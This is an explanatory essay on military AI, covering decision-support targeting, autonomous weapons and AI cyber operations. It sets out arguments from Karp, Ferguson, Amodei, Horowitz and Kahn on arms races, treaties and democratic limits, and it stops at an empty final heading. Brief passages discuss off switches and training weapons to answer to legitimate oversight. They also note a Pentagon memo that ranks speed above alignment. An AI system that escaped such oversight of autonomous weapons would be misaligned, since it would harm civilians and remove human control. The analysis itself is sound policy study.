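# Military AI: arms races between rival states, and whether democracies should build, set rules or refuse

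## What military AI is and what the dispute is about

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing and attacking targets. It predates the current wave of AI. In the late 1980s, the United States developed a program to plan the transport of troops and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), dates the point when military AI became a strategic priority to 2017. That year, the US defence department (the Pentagon) started Project Maven to label drone footage automatically, China published a national plan for AI, and researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose models. These models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, an armed force can adapt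 a model that a company built for office work and programming.

The dispute over military AI involves a factual question and a practical one. The factual question is whether progress in AI raises offensive capability (the ability to damage, disable or seize what an opponent holds, by physical or digital means) whatever governments decide. The practical question is whether democracies should take part in military AI and shape its rules, or refuse. People often argue that if the capability is coming anyway, refusal achieves nothing. Whether that follows depends on which capabilities would arrive regardless and on what exactly a democracy would be refusing.

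### Three kinds of use

In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, singles out three applications as especially risky: decision support, autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir developed for Project Maven. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and flags possible targets such as vehicles and weapons stockpiles. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war against Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Stanley promotes the system, and his claim doesn't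 establish how many of the strikes would have happened without it. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). But Stanley's figure works out to about 340 targets a day, which raises the question of how much thought goes into each approval.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon attacks when the reading fits a general target profile, such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

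This definition is wider than the popular image because it does not require AI, so a landmine qualifies. It is also narrower in that it excludes decision-support software, and a drone does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths from such a system that Ukraine has documented, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Operators picked the general area and software picked the final strike point. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls this partial autonomy, while Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone fully autonomous.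 Under either label, it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because software selected what to hit. The definition excludes a Ukrainian drone that struck a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its radio link, because a person had chosen the tank.

Cyber operations, the remaining kind, use software to break into, spy on or disrupt an opponent's computers, and to protect one's own. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications, is reportedly using a model from the AI company Anthropic for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing a Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic has placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency. It is unclear whether the model has been used in live operations.

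### Existence, access and use

Governments have different degrees of control over whether an offensive AI capability exists, who has access to it, and whether an armed force has fielded it and uses it. The claim that AI raises offensive capability "regardless of policy" fails to distinguish between these three things.

A capability exists once any model or machine can do the task. Anthropic's Mythos, a commercial model, could find and exploit software flaws when the company introduced it in April 2026. A ban on weapons would not have prevented that capability, which only a limit on AI development itself could have done.

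Who can use a model is a separate matter from whether it exists. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and offered it to selected institutions so that they could build defences. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits. Some of the people best placed to use the model could no longer do so.

Access controls can also be evaded. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia ran on a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but which is available there through resale markets. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run it, so access can no longer be controlled. Semafor puts the best open models less than a year behind the leading ones. Anthropic estimates, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, that tools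 comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. If these figures are roughly right, restricting access does little more than delay the spread of these tools, though a year's delay would be valuable to anyone who has a network to repair.

Putting AI into use takes longest, even for a rich and willing armed force. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's digital operations, had to create a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on its most secret networks. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. He named computing power as one of its biggest challenges.

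*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the Army's cyber command is introducing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in stages. A task force that the command set up in April 2026 trains the agents for jobs such as network analyst, starting in a sealed test environment. Human operators check the agents' work, retrain them, and only gradually let them into the Army's real network. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that so far no agent has strayed.

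Maven's progress was similarly slow over a longer period. It began in 2017, but the deputy secretary of defence did not order its conversion into a "program of record", the status that brings stable long-term funding, until March 2026. A war then sped up adoption, and the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September.

Latent capability is what existing AI could do for an armed force if someone adapted it. Fielded capability is what armed forces have bought, integrated, trained with and can use. The gap between them can be wide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, has said that his department historically under-deployed AI, according to Annett and Giordano, who write on strategy for the US National Defense University. Some weapons fall between the two. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports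 that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in select instances in conflict zones but not in a widespread rollout. One such strike proves that the capability exists and has been used, but not that an army has the weapon in numbers, with trained crews and spare parts.

The claim that military AI will arrive "regardless of policy" is most plausible if it means that the technology will exist, less plausible if it means that states will have access to it, and least plausible if it means that they will field it, since fielding depends on people's decisions at nearly every step. A government that buys no military AI lowers its own fielded capability but leaves latent capability, including its rivals', about the same.

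### Terms for rivalry and restraint

An arms race is a build-up in which each rival arms faster because the other does. Two states that buy drones only because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race. The ICRC says outright that an arms race in military AI is under way, but other writers think the phrase misdescribes what is happening.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose a state trains AI agents to find flaws in its own networks. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the agents will also search the neighbour's networks, assumes they will, and trains some too. Both are now worse off, though neither meant to threaten anyone. Secrecy makes this worse. The political scientist Denise Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that states guard their AI capabilities so closely that others cannot judge their intentions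 and assume the worst.

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it. The balance favours the attacker when a cheap drone forces the defender to fire an interceptor that costs many times as much, and the defender when a quick software update closes a hole that an intruder spent months finding. It can differ between kinds of warfare, so there may be no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

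A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. When states agree on a formal limit, verification is how each party checks that the others keep it. A confidence-building measure, such as advance notification, a hotline or shared testing practice, lowers the risk of misreading a rival without requiring any state to give up a weapon.

### Building and rule-making are separate choices

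The slogan "shape the norms or abstain" combines two decisions, whether to build or supply military AI and whether to take part in making the rules. Abstaining means refusing to build or supply it. A state that abstains can still help make the rules, although the slogan suggests otherwise. It can propose a treaty without having any AI weapons, and a state with thousands of them can block one.

The main actors have answered the two questions in different combinations.

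- The United States has declared "Military AI Dominance" its aim, in a January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself.
- China joins its civilian AI industry to its armed forces under a policy of "military-civil fusion", and its laws oblige companies to cooperate with state security organs on request.
- Russia has sent drones into Ukraine whose software selects targets after launch.
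- Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, that draw on satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications to support targeting.
- Ukraine fits drones with modules of chips and cameras that recognise targets and guide the last stretch of flight.
- Middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but no claim to dominance, have driven much of the rule-making, including the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026.
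- AI companies own the strongest models, and by May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all signed major deals with the Pentagon.
- Campaigners, chief among them the coalition Stop Killer Robots, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Attendance at talks is a poor guide to where an actor stands on rules. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using that procedure to block treaty negotiations, which they could do only by taking part in the talks. The table therefore sorts actors by whether they seek new international rules on autonomous weapons, the part of military AI on which states have taken the clearest positions.

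| | Seeks new rules | Seeks no new rules, or takes no part |
|---|---|---|
| Builds or supplies military AI | Build and make rules: France, Germany, Ukraine; China by its stated position | Build without new rules: Russia, Israel, and with qualifications the United States |
| Refuses to build or supply | Refuse and press for rules: Stop Killer Robots and allied campaigners | Stay out of both: a company that declines military work and leaves the rules to others |

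Several of these placements are rough. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments at the CCW conference of November 2026. But diplomats told the Guardian, whose account is relayed in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, that the American delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept. The same account lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. No negotiation on a binding text followed, so that readiness is still untested.

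The positions of France and Germany are less clear. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, from the British campaign group Article 36, reports that both countries declared the draft rules ready for negotiation. RBC-Ukraine reports that both oppose a new binding law and prefer a voluntary agreement. The two reports are compatible if France and Germany want to negotiate the text without making it law.

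People overlook that possibility when they treat support for a treaty as the only measure of seriousness. A report on autonomous weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh many finer points in private that they rarely raise in the talks, so the debate falsely looks like a plain yes or no to a binding instrument. SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard makes the same complaint in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), by contrast, declared in August 2026 that only a move to negotiate a binding treaty would be acceptable that year.

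The coalition's refusal is also narrower than its label in the table suggests. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. It is not campaigning against software that schedules fuel deliveries.

Few openly defend abstention, the last cell. Google, Meta and OpenAI once practised a form of it by barring military use of their models, but all three have since lifted their bans. The closest figures for states come from *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, whose April 2025 count has 129 countries for binding rules, 12 against and 54 undecided. Undecided countries are not necessarily abstaining, though. Mishra and colleagues point out that a small state that could never have afforded to build a model can now license a commercial one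 for military use.

Anthropic does not fit neatly into any cell. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and lost its place as a supplier as a result, while the NSA reportedly went on using Mythos. A company can therefore abstain from particular uses and continue the rest of its business.

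## The case that AI weapons will be built anyway and democracies must lead

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thinks refusals like Anthropic's are a mistake. He has argued since 2023 that AI weapons are coming whatever American engineers decide, so democracies should build the best ones. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of drones and chips. The US defence department has made speed in this race its official doctrine.

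### Palantir's argument

Karp (2023) argued in a New York Times essay, "Our Oppenheimer Moment", that halting advanced AI development would be misguided, because adversaries "will proceed" and American hesitation "will be punished". The title refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose laboratory built the first atomic bombs. More than 33,000 people had by then signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Karp granted that such fears were "not unjustified", and he wanted guardrails to limit how freely AI programs could connect themselves to electrical grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

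The essay draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". On this view, a state that can credibly threaten force gets better terms from its opponents and may never have to fight. Karp therefore presents AI weapons as a way to prevent war. In November 2026 he told shareholders that Palantir was pioneering "a genuine and viable antiwar movement" (Edison, 2026, *Palantir Made $2.3 Billion Last Quarter and Calls Itself Antiwar*).

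Karp expanded the essay into a 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. They argue that software engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence because their industry owes its rise to the country. In an excerpt, they call for a new Manhattan Project for AI and note that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its proposed budget. They give American military supremacy much of the credit for nearly 80 years without a war between great powers, and they expect AI to replace the nuclear bomb as the main deterrent. Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) describes their goal as exclusive American and allied control of the most advanced AI weapons.

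In April 2026 Palantir posted on X *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of Karp and Zamiska's book. In it, they say someone will certainly build AI weapons, so the question is "who will build them and for what purpose". They add that if a US Marine asks for a better rifle or better software, the country should build it, and that citizens can still debate whether a war is right.

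Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that the post was a reply to protesting employees as much as to foreign rivals. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir took over the work. This supports a narrow version of the claim that AI weapons will be built anyway, because Google's refusal changed the supplier but didn't stop the project. It is weaker evidence about states, because Google and Palantir had the same customer, which still wanted the product.

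### Ferguson's strategic argument

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) doubts that even a united group of major powers could fully control the components of AI weapons, because drone designs, explosives, 3D printing, graphics chips and open AI models are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. He calls proposals for arms control "unwise and unlikely to succeed", mainly because he thinks nobody could verify compliance.

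Ferguson also expects AI to replace weapons crews and take over much of the decision-making. No human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and missiles and lasers strike too fast for people to react. A weapon without a crew can be smaller, faster and cheaper, and its owner can accept losing it. He argues that only AI-enabled defences can stop 10,000 AI-enabled drones attacking at once.

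Ferguson is gloomier than Karp about where democracies stand. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, he thinks military power will depend on drone manufacturing, AI capabilities and infrastructure, training data, and the political ability to use them despite resistance from established interests. China dominates drone manufacturing and is close to parity in AI, though it lacks combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. He blames what he regards as an American defeat in Iran on obsolete armed forces, and he counts both Western Europe and Russia among the losers of the new era. If he is right, persuading engineers to work for the Pentagon would not be nearly enough for democracies to lead.

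He also thinks policy can make a difference. He attributes much of China's progress to the failure of US export controls, which implies that better controls would have slowed it.

### The American doctrine

The Department of War's memo of January 2026 makes the race part of how the department is managed. It states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. The memo gives no evidence for ranking the risks this way.

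The memo orders the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Seven flagship projects each have a single accountable leader and report progress every month. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The memo also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", the kind of term at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

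The military services have followed with their own AI strategies. The Department of the Navy has one for an "AI-first" fleet, and the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the department-wide strategy as part of its authority.

Practice looks more cautious than the doctrine. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, from November 2026, Michael says the military is still quite conservative in using AI to fight, and that finding targets depends less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. His account is hard to reconcile with his colleague Stanley's claims about Maven. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, one large Air Force command still tells its staff to follow the department's 2021 responsible-AI guidance.

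### The argument in steps

Put together, these sources yield an argument with five steps.

1. The inputs to AI weapons are civilian and widespread. This is an empirical claim.
2. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever democracies do. This is also empirical, but it is a prediction about what other governments will choose.
3. A democracy that falls behind is in danger. How much AI contributes to winning or deterring wars is an empirical matter. How much of that danger to accept, in exchange for avoiding the dangers of the weapons themselves, is a value judgement.
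4. Restraint by democracies therefore changes only who leads. This is an empirical inference, and it needs the further assumption that restraint on one side has no effect on how fast or how carefully the other side builds.
5. It is better for democracies to lead, so they should build. This is a value judgement.

The claim that AI weapons will be built anyway is strong for small drones and much weaker for large-scale military power. Three of Ferguson's four determinants are physical or informational assets (factories, data centres, combat data) that only a few states have in quantity. Civilian AI does not turn into weapons by itself, and neither the Chinese nor the American government behaves as if it does. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China uses state-directed projects, competitions and procurement to convert civilian progress into military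 capability. The American memo, with its board for removing barriers, is meant to force a similar conversion.

Widespread inputs also make a lead harder to keep. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into Pentagon systems. They can use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to copy the abilities of the publicly released American models those systems are built on. Michael puts China only six months to a year behind in AI development. Karp's side needs the first step of its argument to show that refusal is futile, but that step also counts against the exclusive control that he and Zamiska want.

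The second step is well supported as a claim about the present, given Russia's drones in Ukraine and China's policy of military-civil fusion. Ferguson adds that neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to accept limits on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). But today's programmes do not establish what those governments would do under an agreement that bound everyone.

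The evidence for the third step is more disputed. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected that proponents had little proof that AI wins wars. It appeared just after the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. The article's claim that armed forces had barely adopted machine learning for combat is now out of date. It also argued that the best defence against AI need not be more AI, because Russia's most effective answer to Ukrainian drones was to jam their radio signals. According to Ferguson's essay, cheap chips now let a drone carry its own AI and depend less on a radio link. That partly answers the objection, though jamming still works against drones that need the link.

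In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner compares the claim that everyone is building AI weapons to a teenager's excuse. He thinks proponents should instead emphasise the argument that AI would greatly increase military power, which he says might be true once the armed forces have solved many remaining problems. He flatly rejects the idea that the atomic age is ending. If he is right about that, a nuclear-armed democracy that lagged in AI would still have its strongest deterrent, and falling behind would be less dangerous than Karp suggests.

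### What would change Karp's mind

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Karp told Mathews (2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*) that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints "if we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". He called it "a fact" that they will, and concluded that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use the products.

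Karp spoke of constraints and did not endorse a ban. By "them" he seems to have meant AI products for use against foreign enemies, a much broader class than autonomous weapons. He also said "knew", so a promise from Beijing would not be enough.

Still, the condition shows that Karp's argument here rests on the claim that rivals will have AI weapons, not that the weapons are good in themselves. If China, Russia and Iran accepted a limit and others could check that they kept it, the second step would fail, and by his own account strict law should follow. If they accepted a limit on just one type of weapon, and inspectors could check it, this particular case for building that type would also fail. Much of his disagreement with supporters of a treaty is therefore about whether checking is possible.

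The concession fits poorly with the book, however, because if American supremacy keeps the peace, the United States should want it even when its rivals hold back. The January memo also sets dominance as the goal without making it depend on what anyone else does. A rival who believed either would have little reason to expect the United States to match its restraint.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that calling AI weapons inevitable helps to bring them about. The Nation (2025) describes Karp's programme as support for a new global arms race in which government and industry work closely together. A Chinese planner who reads that Washington seeks exclusive control of the best AI weapons has a reason to speed up development, and American officials can then cite the faster pace as proof that they were right. In *The Technological Republic and the New State Capacity*, a commentary on the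 book, Liao advises China to read it as "both confirmation and warning". This is the reaction that the critics predict, though one commentator's advice is weak evidence of Chinese policy.

Karp's side can reply that rival states acted without his prompting. China published its national AI plan six years before his essay, and Russia had its own reasons to want better drones in Ukraine. This supports the claim that AI weapons will exist, which is no longer in doubt, but it does little to establish how many states will build them, how quickly, and with how much testing. Those depend partly on what states expect of each other.

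A second complaint is that the people making the argument sell the weapons or invest in the companies that do. Palantir (2026) reported $953 million in revenue from the US government for the third quarter of 2026, up 96% in a year and about 41% of its total. Karp has acknowledged since 2023 that his company "has a stake in this debate". Ferguson discloses direct investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI startups, and stakes in six AI venture funds.

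Edison replies on Karp's behalf that a commercial interest doesn't make the case for deterrence false, though it is a reason to examine the case closely. That is fair, and close examination matters more for some steps than for others. Anyone can check whether drone parts are on open sale or whether Russia is using AI, but outsiders have a much harder time checking how well a company's software performs in war, which the third step depends on. Just Security complained that Palantir provided no details or metrics when Karp suggested that software was giving Ukraine an edge.

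The last objection is that being a democracy does not make a country's wars just or its strikes lawful. In February 2026 a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school that American forces had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people, dozens of them children. According to the report of Michael's remarks, an AI targeting system played a part in planning the strike. It is not publicly known whether the system caused the mistake.

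Karp does not trust democratic governments with every use of AI. He told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use it, and NDTV Profit's *Palantir CEO's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he repeated in October that prediction software threatens privacy at home. He would give the same government wide freedom abroad because the targets there are enemies, but an autocracy could make the same argument from military necessity.

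His best answer is that voters decide whether to fight and engineers equip whoever the voters send, just as they would supply a Marine with a rifle. This division of labour is reasonable, but it requires voters to find out how the weapons are used. As of November 2026, the United States had not released the findings of its investigation into the school strike.

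## The case for arming democracies within limits and setting rules from inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Karp that democracies must build military AI, but he wants to limit what their own governments can do with it. The policy scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn favour taking part because they think armed forces that use AI learn how to use it safely, so workable rules should come from those forces. Both arguments rest on the claim that taking part gives democracies influence over the rules.

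### Amodei's limits on his own side

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a level of AI he expects within a few years. It would consist of millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. A government with sole control of such a system might dominate every other country. Unlike Drezner, he doubts that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He doesn't claim to know that AI could do this, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it couldn't.

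He also argues that democracies cannot escape the problem by stopping, because even if all their companies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on and nobody has a way to make them stop. But he thinks a modest slowdown is possible. If democracies denied China advanced chips for a few years, they could gain time and use some of it to build more carefully.

Karp trusts democratic governments with AI weapons, but Amodei is less sure. He argues that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom refuse, and that a government with a drone army would need far fewer. He compares military AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

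Under this rule, he would prohibit domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with safeguards, because both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee the weapons.

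Amodei's rule is fairly clear about what a government may do to its own citizens but vague about what it may do to foreigners. A democracy doesn't become more autocratic by mistakenly bombing a school abroad, so the rule doesn't cover that case. Amodei says certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, but he doesn't specify which.

His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes banning all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, by police as well as soldiers. He would also require the weapons, and especially any system that coordinates them, to be subject to oversight by courts, legislatures and senior commanders instead of obeying every order. A court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both.

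Each design has a weak point. Judges can use a switch only if they learn of an abuse in time, and an enemy who forged a court order might disable an army. A weapon that has to recognise legitimate authority can misidentify it.

### A coalition with conditions

The June essay also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another with drones, cyber defences and intelligence that they produced together. In return, each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other states as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

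Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues made a similar argument earlier in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), urging the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. Amodei thanks two of the four authors in his June essay.

The conditions would be hardest to enforce against the United States, the most important member, because its companies design most of the chips that the coalition is built on sharing. The coalition could threaten to expel a small state for spying on its citizens, but it could hardly expel the United States. Other members would have some leverage, since the supply chain also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but using it would put their own defence at risk.

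### Rules from the people who use the systems

Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2022 to 2024 and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz describes how trust in a new technology tends to develop. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. As they gain knowledge and experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do.

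He expects armed forces to get there partly because they "want their systems to work", and an unsafe weapon does not work well. In 2003, for example, the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, in part because automation left its operators unsure what it was doing. After the second case, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

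This motive is strongest when the victims are on the army's own side. A system that misidentifies foreign civilians may still work well enough for the army using it, so the army's self-interest protects those civilians less.

The best direct evidence on trust comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical scenario, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task.

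That fits the theory, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, and probably few had relied on such a system in combat. The paper also cites contrary earlier research, in which people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators who use a good targeting system every day might therefore stop checking its output.

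The rules Horowitz and Kahn favour are mostly confidence-building measures. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, which would make it easier to recognise a malfunction as an accident. If a software fault caused an uncrewed boat to ram a rival's ship, the boat's owner would have a channel for explaining what had happened, and the rival would have some reason to believe the explanation.

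He expects modest benefits from this. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly", and that a new one would work best in peacetime. Outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is, and sharing safety methods might help a rival build more reliable weapons. He would start with techniques that add safety without adding capability. Permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, are one example, but he admits that the AI equivalent is unclear.

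In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024), Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that such measures have to accumulate. Kahn notes that the Cold War hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1975 commitment to announce large troop movements each dealt with a narrow part of the same problem. The weakness of any one measure is therefore not a decisive objection.

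Horowitz and Kahn also worry about rules written without the people who use the systems. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, they warn that diplomats could regulate systems that no longer resemble those in the field, while armed forces deploy AI under a patchwork of policies and learn little from one another.

### What taking part is supposed to buy

Amodei and the scholars rely on several different mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

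Both rely on democracies setting an example for other states. Amodei wants democracies to set strict limits at home and then use them as the precedent for an international taboo. The United States published an early policy on autonomy in weapons but did not at first press other states to copy it, which Kahn calls a missed opportunity. Nearly 60 states had endorsed its later Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. But the declaration did not win over China, the main US rival, which responded with its own Global AI Initiative, according to Lawfare. Better evidence that example works would be a state that changed how it tests or uses its weapons after another state had done so first, particularly if the two were not allies.

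The coalition would rely on conditions of membership. It would be working if a government gave up a surveillance programme to join, or if members punished one of their own for breaking the rules. No such coalition exists yet, so there is no record to examine.

Technical standards are the scholars' main mechanism and the easiest to test. If they work, units that adopt them should have fewer accidents and catch more of the software's mistakes, and rivals should notify each other when something goes wrong. But armed forces hold most of the data needed to check this. Standards also spread only among users who want the same thing. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia might still agree to exchange notices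 about runaway drones, since it too would want to avoid an accidental war.

The last mechanism is that a lead in AI would give democracies more bargaining power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would help them get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wants liberal democracy to have "a strong hand" in negotiating the order that follows powerful AI. If China made a concession after the lead widened that it had refused before, that would be good evidence for this mechanism.

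Anthropic says a government could field a new AI capability in weeks, but Maven's slow progress suggests that a lead in models takes much longer to become a lead in weapons.

A bigger problem is that bargaining weight helps to produce rules only if the state that has it wants them. The United States leads in AI, yet in February 2026 both it and China declined to endorse the document from the third REAIM summit. Only 35 states supported the document, down from about 60 at each of the earlier two summits. Middle powers, which do not lead in AI, kept the process going. Taking part in talks can let a state block a rule, as at the CCW, but it is much less clear that building the best weapons gives a state the power or the desire to write one.

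### Arming first and the view from Beijing

Some critics think Amodei's plan would cause the danger it is meant to prevent. The magazine Current Affairs argues that the logic of "if we don't build it, they will" leads to an arms race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach to China risks conflict and undermines progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The coalition looks like a security dilemma. Its members would pool drones and intelligence for their own safety and cut China off from chips, and China would have good reason to see this as encirclement.

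Amodei's own words make that reading easier. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. When Patel pressed him, he said he had been exploring the stronger view and wasn't necessarily endorsing it, but a Chinese official has little reason to rely on that distinction. Amodei also conceded that committing to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to take destabilising steps.

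Anthropic replies that a close race is more dangerous, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It argues that a comfortable lead would leave room for caution and make talks with China on AI safety more productive.

This is a reasonable argument if the leader uses its lead that way. The Pentagon put speed before alignment in its January memo, when the United States was already ahead, which suggests that the United States might not. Trying to pull away could also make China try harder to keep up, so the attempt might produce a close race and never a comfortable lead.

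Amodei can also point out that the coalition is open to any government that meets its standards. A government that could survive without AI surveillance could accept that offer. But the Chinese Communist Party relies on surveillance to stay in power, so it may see the offer as a demand to give up that power.

Like Karp, Amodei has a commercial interest in the policies he supports. Anthropic sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies use the story of a race with China to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Amodei, however, asks for binding regulation of his own industry and lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse AI to seize power.

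### Whether the limits would last

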